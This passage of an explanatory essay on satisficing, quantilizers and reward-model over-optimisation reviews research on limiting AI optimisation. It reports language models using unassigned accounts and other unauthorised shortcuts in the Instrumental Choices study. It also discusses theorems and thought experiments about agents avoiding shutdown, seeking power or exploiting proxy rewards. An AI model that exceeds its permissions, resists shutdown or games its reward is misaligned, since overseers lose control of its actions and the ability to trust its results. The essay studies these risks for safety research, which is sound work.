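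Another option is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that an agent can reach the best state if its proxy always tracks the features to which true utility is currently most and least sensitive, while all other features stay constant. But the designers would have to measure those sensitivities, and if they could, they would have little need for a proxy. Neth also considers using a set of proxies, as Coste and colleagues do, but objects that they can all miss a feature nobody can measure.

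In inverse reward design, the designer writes a narrow reward and the robot considers many broader ones, which looks like an attempt to escape the dilemma. However, the robot can consider only rewards it can express. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue colour values and scores it by a weighted sum of them. Probably no weights would come close to the true reward, so the robot could not represent what Alice wants, however carefully it reasoned about her.

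Despite the dilemma, a better objective can still be worth pursuing. Neth notes that finding and maximising true utility is worthwhile whenever doing so uses up less utility than maximising the proxy would lose. In the example with happiness and beauty, maximising the proxy loses about 2.4 out of a possible 6.64, so even an improvement that takes a lot of effort could be worthwhile. But the designers would need some idea of true utility to know how large the loss was.

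## The case that satisficing agents stay dangerous

Critics argue that an agent can be content with very little and still choose a disastrous way of getting it, so a modest standard may not protect designers who can't write an objective good enough to maximise. This danger is separate from over-optimisation. An agent that has to fetch ten jars of honey might bring exactly ten real jars, without faking the count or exceeding it, but lock the shopkeeper in the cellar to make sure of getting them.

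### Many plans meet a low standard

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that is satisfied once it expects to make at least 9 paperclips, for example through a 90 per cent chance of making ten. Suppose the agent can rewrite its own program. A version that maximised paperclips would expect to make at least as many as a version that stops at 9. So if any plan meets the standard, the agent can also meet it by becoming a maximiser and leaving the maximiser to find the plan, which may be less work. One commenter added that an agent unable to change its own program could build a separate maximiser. That machine might keep making paperclips long after the satisficer's standard was met.

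This argument shows only that a satisficer may become a maximiser. Another commenter gave a case in which it must. Sally, a satisficer with a standard of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her standard. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will refuse the 9 and get 10, so she expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

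Sally could avoid the rewriting by choosing a whole strategy in advance, including a commitment to refuse the first prize. But a maximiser would do the same, and Sally has no other option because her standard equals the best expected result available. With a standard of 8.5, she could stay as she is.

Part of the dispute is about what "content with 9" means. If the agent needs an *average* of 9 paperclips, it can accept a gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the average is 10. If it instead gives no value to any paperclip after the ninth, it will reject that gamble, but it is then a maximiser with a capped score, and it can always gain a little by becoming more certain that it has nine. Armstrong worries that such an agent might count its paperclips obsessively.

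Armstrong wrote several more posts on the subject in 2015, listed on GreaterWrong's *Satisficer* page. By then he thought the bigger problem was that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. Suppose an agent can meet its standard by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, but it could also turn itself into a maximiser of almost anything else, as long as the button still got pressed, or take over the world before pressing it. Nothing in the standard limits the agent to the minimum necessary, though people imagine that satisficers behave that way.

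Such an agent's behaviour therefore depends on the order in which it considers plans, or on how it chooses among the acceptable ones. Defenders of satisficing can accept this and design that part of the agent too. One way is to draw plans from a trusted base distribution, as a quantilizer does. If the people demonstrating a job hand it over to an unrestrained optimiser once in 100,000 times, a 0.1-quantilizer will do so at most once in 10,000. But the protection is weaker for jobs in which people use such optimisers more often. If the demonstrations come from software engineers who start an optimiser in one task out of twenty, the limit rises to one in two.

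The other way is to choose among acceptable plans by explicit safety criteria, as in Dima and colleagues' agents with target ranges. Jobst Heitzig, a co-author, prefers this to random choice because dangerous plans may be too common for randomness to avoid. An upper limit on the target also helps. An agent that must bring home exactly ten jars of honey can't delegate the job to a maximiser, which would bring too many. It could still build a machine that maximises the *probability* of exactly ten jars, so the upper limit excludes only some maximisers.

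In the comments, Armstrong says it would be very tricky to program a ban on unleashing a maximiser or anything like one, and a reader suspects that defining "safe" for a satisficer is as hard as writing a safe utility function. The reader probably overstates the difficulty. A maximiser's utility function has to be right about whichever plan it ranks highest. A satisficer's safety criterion must reject the dangerous plans, but it can be crude and reject many harmless ones too, because other harmless plans will usually meet a modest standard.

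### Making sure of a modest goal

An agent can put unlimited effort into a limited goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* retells an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine has to prove a single mathematical conjecture. The machine turns the whole Earth into computing equipment, leaving no resources for people, because every extra computer raises its chance of finding a proof.

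Minsky's machine is built to find only one proof, but it maximises the probability of finding it. A satisficer would accept some lower probability. Suppose an honest plan succeeds 97 per cent of the time and otherwise fails because somebody switches the machine off before it finishes. That plan meets a standard of 95 per cent, but to meet a standard of 99 per cent the machine would have to make people less likely to switch it off. So a satisficer is most likely to come into conflict with people when its standard is higher than permitted methods can reach.

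Some evidence from language models fits this. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a useful shortcut. In one task, the model has to submit a computing job before a deadline, and can either ask for a larger quota or use a more powerful account that nobody assigned to it. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in similar runs where it was open. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

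These models were not designed as satisficers, and the shortcuts they took were minor. But the tasks had a definite end, and the models completed 98.9 per cent of them when an official route was open. They were more likely to break rules when they could not finish a task otherwise. A designer who wants a modest goal to stay harmless should therefore let the agent report failure and treat that as an acceptable outcome.

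Modest goals may also make an agent less inclined to fight. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that a satisficer would rather make small requests, which people are likely to grant, than risk defeat by attempting a takeover. An agent that is sure to win no longer has this reason to hold back, and the same is true of Forethought's risk-averse systems. A reader of Forethought's proposal pointed out that if such systems rebel only when nobody can stop them, people will never get a warning from a failed attempt. The reply was that a system could give a similar warning, without the damage, by accepting payment for evidence that it or others are misaligned.

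### Counting goals

The mathematical version of the worry concerns how many possible goals give an agent a reason to keep operating. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a result of this kind for maximisers in 2021, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended it to satisficers and many other agents in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. Death is worth 10 in two of them, 5 in two and 0 in two.

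| How the agent chooses an outcome | Chance of dying if death is worth 10 | If death is worth 5 | If death is worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the most valuable | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Picks at random from those worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Quantilizes with q = 0.5, all outcomes equally likely in the base distribution | 67% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| Picks at random from all three | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

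The average is the same for every rule because each rule uses only the values. Swapping the values of death and the cherry also swaps the agent's chances of choosing them. Over all six orders, the agent therefore chooses each outcome equally often, and two of the three outcomes require survival.

Turner and Tadepalli call a rule *retargetable* if changing the goal in this way redirects the choice. Their theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Suppose that one set of options contains n copies of another, as the two fruits contain two copies of the one outcome of death. Then for any starting goal, the rearrangements that make the larger set the likelier choice outnumber those that favour the smaller set by at least n to one. If survival led to a thousand outcomes, the ratio would be at least a thousand to one.

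The theorem is about agents that can pick a final outcome and steer towards it. In Pac-Man, an agent that picks a final outcome at random and can reach it usually has to keep Pac-Man alive first, whereas one that presses buttons at random usually gets him killed early.

Heitzig doubted that the theorem applies to target-range agents. He had seen Turner claim that no scheme based on expected utility avoids the problem, but he had found no proof and suspected that the claim relied on an unstated assumption that the agent chooses at random among acceptable plans. Turner and Tadepalli's paper contains a proof that doesn't require random choice. However, the proof assumes that only expected utility affects the decision, which is false if the agent also uses a safety criterion.

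Suppose the ghost in the Pac-Man example is replaced with an off switch, and the satisficer chooses, from the outcomes worth at least 3, the one that leaves it the fewest options. It now accepts shutdown in four of the six orderings instead of avoiding it in most. Using the same rule to break ties doesn't change the maximiser's choices, because it always has a single best outcome. It accepts shutdown in only two orderings. With a thousand ways to carry on and a standard that half of all outcomes meet, the satisficer would still accept shutdown in about half of the orderings, compared with about one in a thousand for the maximiser.

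So Heitzig's reply succeeds against the theorem, but it doesn't establish that his team's agents are safe. An agent that lets someone switch it off at the start has usually not done its task, so shutdown often fails the standard and is ruled out before the criterion applies. The criterion then compares only plans that keep the agent running. Heitzig suggests measuring how much power each plan would give the agent, for instance by the number of states it could reach. Counting them exactly may take too much computation, so the agent would need an approximation. He also thinks that a safe system must refuse even modest tasks if they conflict with other people's goals.

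A trusted base distribution also breaks the assumption of Turner and Tadepalli's theorem for quantilizers, which is that every option is equally likely under the base distribution. Suppose the base distribution gives shutdown a probability of 98 per cent and each of the two other outcomes 1 per cent. A 0.5-quantilizer then accepts shutdown at least 96 per cent of the time, however the values are assigned to the outcomes. A 0.01-quantilizer accepts shutdown only when it is worth 10, as a maximiser does. The base distribution can therefore protect against power-seeking, but enough optimisation pressure removes the protection.

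In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether we can learn anything about real agents by counting goals, as the 2021 theorem does. He imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options doesn't make a life of crime any more likely. Similarly, an agent's goals come from its training, which doesn't shuffle values at random.

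Thorstad also imagines replacing the off switch with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of any goal favour going there, so designers would have an easy way to retire an agent. One could object that a sensible agent would see little difference between these states, but if so, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, which also weakens the argument that agents will avoid the off switch.

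This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, and Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that people will build power-seeking agents. Keeping one's options open is also very different from taking power from everybody else. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with. Despite these objections, the theorem still supports a more limited conclusion about satisficing. If most of the goals an agent might have would lead a maximiser to avoid shutdown, a lower threshold alone gives no general reason to expect a satisficer to behave better.

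### A maximiser with a few bits to spend

A different objection applies specifically to quantilizers. In a 2021 post on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, the user itaibn0 argued that a quantilizer performs about as well as a maximiser that can output only log2(1/q) bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. That is about 3.3 bits for a 0.1-quantilizer and about 20 bits when q is one millionth.

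A quantilizer and a maximiser limited to short descriptions can roughly match each other's scores when their limits are comparable. Suppose the plans in the base distribution are computer programs generated by flipping a coin for each bit. Any given 20-bit program then appears about once in a million tries, so a quantilizer with q at a millionth must choose something that scores at least as well as the best 20-bit program. Conversely, in a fixed list of random plans, the first one from the top millionth probably appears within the first few million entries. Writing down its position takes little more than 20 bits, so a maximiser limited to that many bits can select it.

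MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI system's output to keep it safe, and had generally found this unsatisfactory. itaibn0 concluded that quantilizers fail too, arguing that a quantilizer needs more than a few bits to do anything impressive, and that one with enough bits to be useful could also be dangerous.

The equivalence holds, up to a fixed number of extra bits, but the conclusion depends on the base distribution. If a robot's base distribution consists of random motor commands, nearly all of them make it twitch on the floor, and it needs an enormous number of bits to make coffee. If the base distribution instead comes from people who steer the robot with a joystick and make coffee half the time, two bits, or q = 0.25, are enough to succeed every time, provided that the proxy recognises coffee. Two bits are enough because the people supply most of the skill and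 the optimiser only selects among the things they might have done.

The harm bound makes this more precise. Let u be the share of the base distribution that consists of safe plans good enough for the task, and h the share of harmful plans that score at least as well. A quantilizer that always completes the task can set q as high as u + h, and then

chance of a harmful plan = h / (u + h)

Suppose people find a useful plan one time in a million, and a harmful one that looks as good one time in a trillion. A quantilizer then has about a one-in-a-million chance of picking a harmful plan, even though it uses 20 bits of optimisation. Usefulness and risk rise together only if harmful plans are about as common as useful ones. That may well be true of random programs, since a program that seizes more computers could be shorter than one that designs a drug, but it is much less likely to be true of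 human behaviour on a familiar job.

However, long tasks can change the ratio. In *The murderous shortcut*, Kwa (2024) describes a game in which an agent builds a Lego tower next to a person and has to place a brick at every step. Under the base distribution, the agent places a sound brick a quarter of the time, a wobbly brick a quarter of the time, and does nothing almost half the time. With a probability p of 10^−20 per step, it kills the person and places a sound brick. Kwa then keeps only the sequences that complete the tower, much as a quantilizer would.

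If wobbly bricks are acceptable, killing the person gives no lasting advantage, and its probability over 75 steps is about 10^−18. In the other version of the game, the person is clumsy and will knock over the tower if it contains a wobbly brick. Once the person is dead, wobbly bricks are safe to use, so every later step is twice as likely to succeed. For a tower of N steps,

odds of a killing ≈ 4p × (2^N − 1)

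The agent is more likely than not to kill the person once the tower takes 65 steps, and at 75 steps the probability exceeds 99 per cent.

Taylor's bound still holds here, but it gives no protection. Only about one sequence in 10^42 (139 bits of selection) completes a 75-step tower, while about one in 10^18 (60 bits) includes a killing. q is therefore so small that the bound, k/q, allows the probability of a killing to reach 1.

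Kwa admits that the game is unrealistic, and an agent following its base distribution builds particularly badly. If 99 per cent of the bricks it placed were sound, killing the person would make each later step only about 1 per cent likelier to succeed, and the agent wouldn't become more likely than not to kill until the tower took about 4,000 steps.

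## Whether the proxy fails only at its extremes

Stopping early helps only if the proxy is a decent guide up to the point where the agent stops. If the proxy is sound at ordinary scores and fails only at very high ones, an agent with a modest threshold gets most of the benefit and little of the harm. If the proxy is wrong throughout, a threshold only slows the damage, and the designers would do better to ignore the score. The rare exploit among a thousand actions was a fault at the extremes, and a threshold of 0.7 worked well against it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* included a proxy that overrated a common output, and even a restrained method then brought true reward down to 0.04. The dispute over satisficing therefore depends partly on which kind of fault is typical.

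### Where full optimisation ends

The model behind Neth's example of happiness and beauty comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which illustrates it with a website that recommends content. The website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four features. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement as the proxy.

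Suppose no feature can fall below zero, and the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. The agent raises the first two equally and lowers the other two equally, without wasting any resources.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
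| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility rises until the proxy reaches 10. Even at 14, which is 99 per cent of the maximum, the site is no worse off than at the start. An agent with almost any threshold below the maximum would do some good here.

Suppose the designers had instead chosen diversity plus well-being as the proxy. It starts at 14, and every increase from there lowers true utility. The previous proxy also leaves out two of the four features, but it is useful over most of its range.

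Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the difference by a feature's *sensitivity*, which is how much true utility changes per unit of resources put into the feature. At the start, revenue and engagement are seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, because the site has so little revenue and engagement. They prove that a proxy built from the most sensitive features is a reliable guide to true utility near the starting point, provided the agent wastes no resources. Without that condition, an agent could wreck the community for a tiny gain in revenue, and no proxy that left out well-being would be safe even briefly.

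Their best-known theorem assumes that more of a measured feature always raises the proxy, and that more of any feature always uses up resources. Under these assumptions, if the agent maximises the proxy and settles in a final state, every unmeasured feature ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could still raise the proxy by trading a little of it for more of a measured feature.

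But the lowest possible value may not be very low, so a second theorem adds a condition called *compactness*, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, true utility eventually falls below any given level, as long as some unmeasured feature can fall far enough.

Neth finds this condition too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because a feature may have a floor that prevents serious harm. In the example of happiness and beauty, the agent that started at ⟨2, 2⟩ ended slightly better off because beauty could not go below zero. It is too strong because it excludes every true utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can obviously fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes two other conditions:

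- *Minimal Balance*: in every state with the highest reachable true utility, at least one unmeasured feature is above its minimum. Full optimisation of the proxy then never reaches the best state.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmeasured feature is above its minimum now, and every reachable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Full optimisation then ends worse than doing nothing.

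No reachable world without beauty has a true utility above 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at ⟨3, 3⟩, which is worth 6, and fails at ⟨2, 2⟩, which is worth 4. Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. The agent leaves the recommendation site worse off even though the site doesn't satisfy the condition, since a site with no community well-being could still reach a true utility of 17.3 by balancing the other three features.

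Both conditions are plausible for most things people care about. Neth compares Minimal Balance to a negotiation over fixed resources, in which a good settlement would leave something for at least one of the absent parties. But the theorems cover only the long run, and Neth acknowledges that they can't be used to predict how soon the harm begins without further assumptions about the agent's path. An advocate of thresholds can accept all of them, because a threshold is meant to stop the agent before it reaches the maximum. The theorems give a good reason not to maximise a narrow proxy, but they don't show how useful the proxy is before that point. For example, Minimal Balance holds for both of the site's proxies, including the one that is useful up to 99 per cent of its maximum.

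### The curves that researchers measured

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a real proxy stays useful when a language model is optimised against it. In place of human judgement, they used a "gold-standard" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold-standard model.

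Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and count true reward from that model's average. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The α term represents the early gains, and β determines how quickly the proxy's faults overtake them. With a little calculus, one can work out how much of the highest possible gain remains if a developer stops too early or too late.

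| Distance d, compared with the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | −195% | 0% |

These curves favour limiting optimisation. A developer who stops halfway to the peak still gets at least three quarters of the possible gain. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, so a threshold at about half of the proxy's rise to the peak would do nearly as well. Going too far eventually leaves the model worse than it was at first, which stopping too early never does.

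With best-of-n, it takes many more draws to lose the gain in true reward than to maximise it. If true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 2.5, which takes 32 draws, the gain disappears only at a divergence of 10, which takes about 60,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning breaks down very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

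Larger reward models made better proxies. The constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and under reinforcement learning only β needed to change, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. Its true reward still peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve similar results, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't simply be applied to the other.

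Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected that failures outside the range of the training data caused most of the decline. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would reward length without limit, even where extra length no longer helps. A threshold works well against such faults. However, they inferred this explanation from the shape of the curves and did not trace individual faults.

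If they are right, fresh labels should let optimisation go further before the decline begins. They calculated what would happen if developers repeatedly trained a new proxy on the optimised model's outputs. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, two rounds would double both the distance to the peak and the gain at the peak. This assumes that the constants stay the same in each round, which they did not test. They also expected the pattern to hold only up to some number of rounds.

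Later work has largely confirmed the rise and fall. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found it in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes it as the recurring pattern in training runs, with training reward climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. The main exception among the results so far is Coste and colleagues' cautious ensembles, which avoided the fall under best-of-n.

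The 2022 experiments found no clean rule for the effect of more data, but Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. They used a gold-standard model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the highest true reward by only about 40 per cent. The logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well for their smallest proxy, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form.

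All these measurements probably make proxies look sounder at ordinary scores than they are, because they treat the gold-standard model as correct by definition. Real labellers sometimes choose responses that only appear to be what they want. A labeller who likes flattery likes it in everyday responses as well as strange ones, so this fault affects ordinary scores too, and these experiments can't measure it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that stronger models might not follow the same pattern.

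### Rare but enormous errors

A proxy may fail at high scores because it occasionally makes huge mistakes. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial losses, and *light-tailed* otherwise, as with a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues proved that this distinction determines whether a KL limit can work.

Suppose the chance that a proxy overrates an output by at least x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. An agent behaves as before, except that it occasionally produces an output that the proxy overrates by a very large amount.

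| How often it does this | Smallest error on these outputs | Amount added to the average proxy score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 150 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 billion | 1,500 | 0.00005 |

The average score increases without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. True utility stays the same because the agent's behaviour has hardly changed. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.003 can add at most 0.08 to the average score.

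Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the term means only that optimisation achieves nothing. They don't claim that training would find these policies. Limiting each action's probability protects better against this failure than limiting KL divergence. In the first row, the original model produces such extreme outputs one time in a billion, so a 0.01-quantilizer would produce them at most once in 10 million.

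Developers could also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. But this can create a new problem if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For instance, a trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for an agent that picks at random from the options above a threshold, which they suggest as a model of satisficing. For example, suppose an option's true utility is the number of heads flipped before the first tail, which averages 1. The proxy is accurate for 99 per cent of options. For the rest, it adds an error of at least 1, and a share 1/x² of these errors are x or larger.

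| Threshold | Accepted options that pass only because of an error | Average true utility | Average if every score were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3% | 5.9 | 6 |
| 10 | 13% | 9.8 | 11 |
| 15 | 64% | 6.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 97% | 2.0 | 21 |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 1.2 | 31 |

Very good options become rare faster than very large errors do, so the options that pass a high enough threshold are almost all there because of errors. Their average true utility then falls back to that of an option picked at random. This is close to an ideal case for satisficing, since a threshold of 10 is excellent and a threshold of 30 is nearly useless.

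Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They also prove this for a rising threshold, under a slightly stricter condition on the tail. The earlier calculation with normal errors is one such case, and in these cases stopping at a threshold only loses value.

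Heavy-tailed errors would normally make the proxy's scores heavy-tailed, which researchers can check without knowing true utility. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random text with each of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The small model's scores looked light-tailed, as did Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts, but Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous.

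They also used a search algorithm to look for text that Starling greatly overrated. The highest-scoring text it found scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3, and the chatbot would almost never have written it. Using that text 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of more than 13 and add less than 0.03 to the average score. A stronger search might find text that Starling overrates even more, since there are more than 10^2000 possible texts.

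So huge errors probably don't explain why these kinds of reward model fail. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on true utility. In one of their examples, true utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy makes errors only on middling options, whose true utility is between −1 and 1. These errors have a standard deviation of 2 and average zero at every level of true utility. An option with an extremely high score is then almost certainly a middling one with a large positive error, because options with true utility that high are much rarer. Raising the threshold indefinitely therefore can't bring average true utility above 1.

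Such errors can stop true utility from rising, but it falls only if the outputs with the largest errors are also bad. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because a policy that seeks out errors may also introduce features that people dislike. They say that more research is needed to find the cause, and mention another possible explanation, that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

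Their explanation fits both a proxy that fails only at high scores and one that is wrong throughout. In the measured curves, true reward rose before it fell, which favours the first possibility, at least for proxies that learn from a gold-standard model.

### How much a designer would have to specify

A more pessimistic argument is that a very capable agent can reach so many unfamiliar outcomes that any practical proxy will mis-score the ones the agent chooses. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* formalises this as a theorem about information. In its model, the designer writes an objective before knowing which outcomes will be possible. The agent then learns how the world works and picks the plan that scores best.

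Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. An extremely capable agent with an arbitrary objective is much worse, because it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety level somewhere between the two. If the objective is to avoid this, then

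bits of information it needs ≥ (1/a) × [s × log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) × log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))]

Here s is the safety level, b is roughly the value that a capable agent produces with an arbitrary objective, and a is the chance that such an agent could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried. The part in square brackets grows with the amount of information needed to identify one safe outcome. Dividing by a accounts for the fallbacks needed in case a safe outcome turns out to be impossible.

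With s = 0.5, b = 0.001 and a equal to one in a million, the objective needs about 4 million bits. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so this is over 13 times what Aouad and colleagues' largest data set could provide. The paper's rough estimate is far higher for a coding agent that runs a company's software, because specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

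The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others. Real reward models, however, generalise from the responses they learn from and give useful scores to new ones. The paper therefore adds a version in which outcomes fall into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group.

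Marklund and colleagues argue that this doesn't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This is reasonable for narrow groups of outcomes but less convincing for broad ones. For example, power companies can supply electricity in many ways, and at least one is nearly always available. If people's values follow broad categories like this, a is close to 1 and the number of bits could be small. The theorem raises a serious problem for objectives that have to grade each outcome separately, but it doesn't establish that human values are like that.

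The same paper offers some hope for limited optimisation. Let λ be the optimisation pressure, and let the agent maximise

λ × average proxy reward − KL divergence from its uninformed behaviour

For any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy that uses no more than that amount and a value of λ at which the agent does better than with no optimisation. The theorem's only other condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

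A short calculation explains why so little information is enough. When λ is very small,

change in true reward ≈ λ × covariance of proxy reward and true reward

where the covariance is taken over the agent's ordinary behaviour. It is positive if better-scoring behaviour tends to be truly better. Slight optimisation therefore helps whenever the proxy is even weakly right about ordinary behaviour, no matter how absurd its judgements are elsewhere. If the covariance is negative, even the gentlest pressure does harm, and no small value of λ will help.

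But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and a designer's proxy may not be suitable. It gives no way to find the right λ and no estimate of the gain, which could be tiny. Designers can at least check the covariance by sampling ordinary outputs and having people judge them carefully. This would expose a proxy that is wrong throughout, but not the point at which a sound proxy starts to fail, because a sample of ordinary outputs contains few extreme ones. In the coin example, only about one option in 900 scores 10 or more.

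Aouad and colleagues come closest to a rule for the amount. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and nobody can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a looser limit can't raise this ceiling. They therefore recommend setting K to about log(pM). If p were 1 per cent, this would be about 1.8 for 600 comparisons and 8 for 300,000.

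Nobody knows p for a real system, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a limit than for setting the first one. A hundred times as many comparisons would justify raising K by about 4.6, whatever p is. The formula also gives an upper bound on the gain but doesn't predict when true reward will start to fall. Aouad and colleagues found the peak in their experiments by consulting the gold-standard model, which a developer with only a proxy can't do.

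## Whether thresholds and early stopping work in trained models

Several research groups have tested thresholds and stopping rules in trained systems. Nearly all of them used a stand-in for true utility to set the threshold.

### Thresholds on reward models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) takes its idea from Simon's 1956 paper. It presents SITAlign, which steers a language model as it generates text, without retraining it. SITAlign maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, only to reach a threshold. At each step it considers ten candidates for the next word or part of a word, samples continuations from each, and scores the continuations with every reward model. It then favours candidates that raise the main reward, giving extra weight to any other reward at risk of missing its threshold. A KL penalty keeps the output close to the original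 model's.

SITAlign's developers first tested whether there is a harmlessness score above which further increases matter little. They had a chatbot, Zephyr-7B, answer prompts from a safety dataset, and scored the answers with a reward model whose scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged about 90 per cent of the answers scoring above −12 to be harmless, so the developers saw little need to push the score higher. But about a tenth of the answers above that threshold were still harmful, which is a lot for a safety threshold. Nobody had optimised the chatbot against this score, either, and doing so could fill the range above −12 with answers that the reward model overrates.

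In the main test, GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of a baseline model. With the threshold at −12, SITAlign won or tied half of the harmlessness comparisons. Its win-or-tie rate on helpfulness was 22.3 points higher than that of MOD, which maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, but MOD did better on harmlessness. Raising SITAlign's threshold reduced helpfulness, while harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off.

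A threshold therefore seems a convenient way to trade one reward against another. The experiment doesn't show that a threshold prevents over-optimisation, because SITAlign still maximises helpfulness, and *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves that question to future research. The developers also used GPT-4's judgements to choose the threshold and to grade the results, so any fault in those judgements would affect both.

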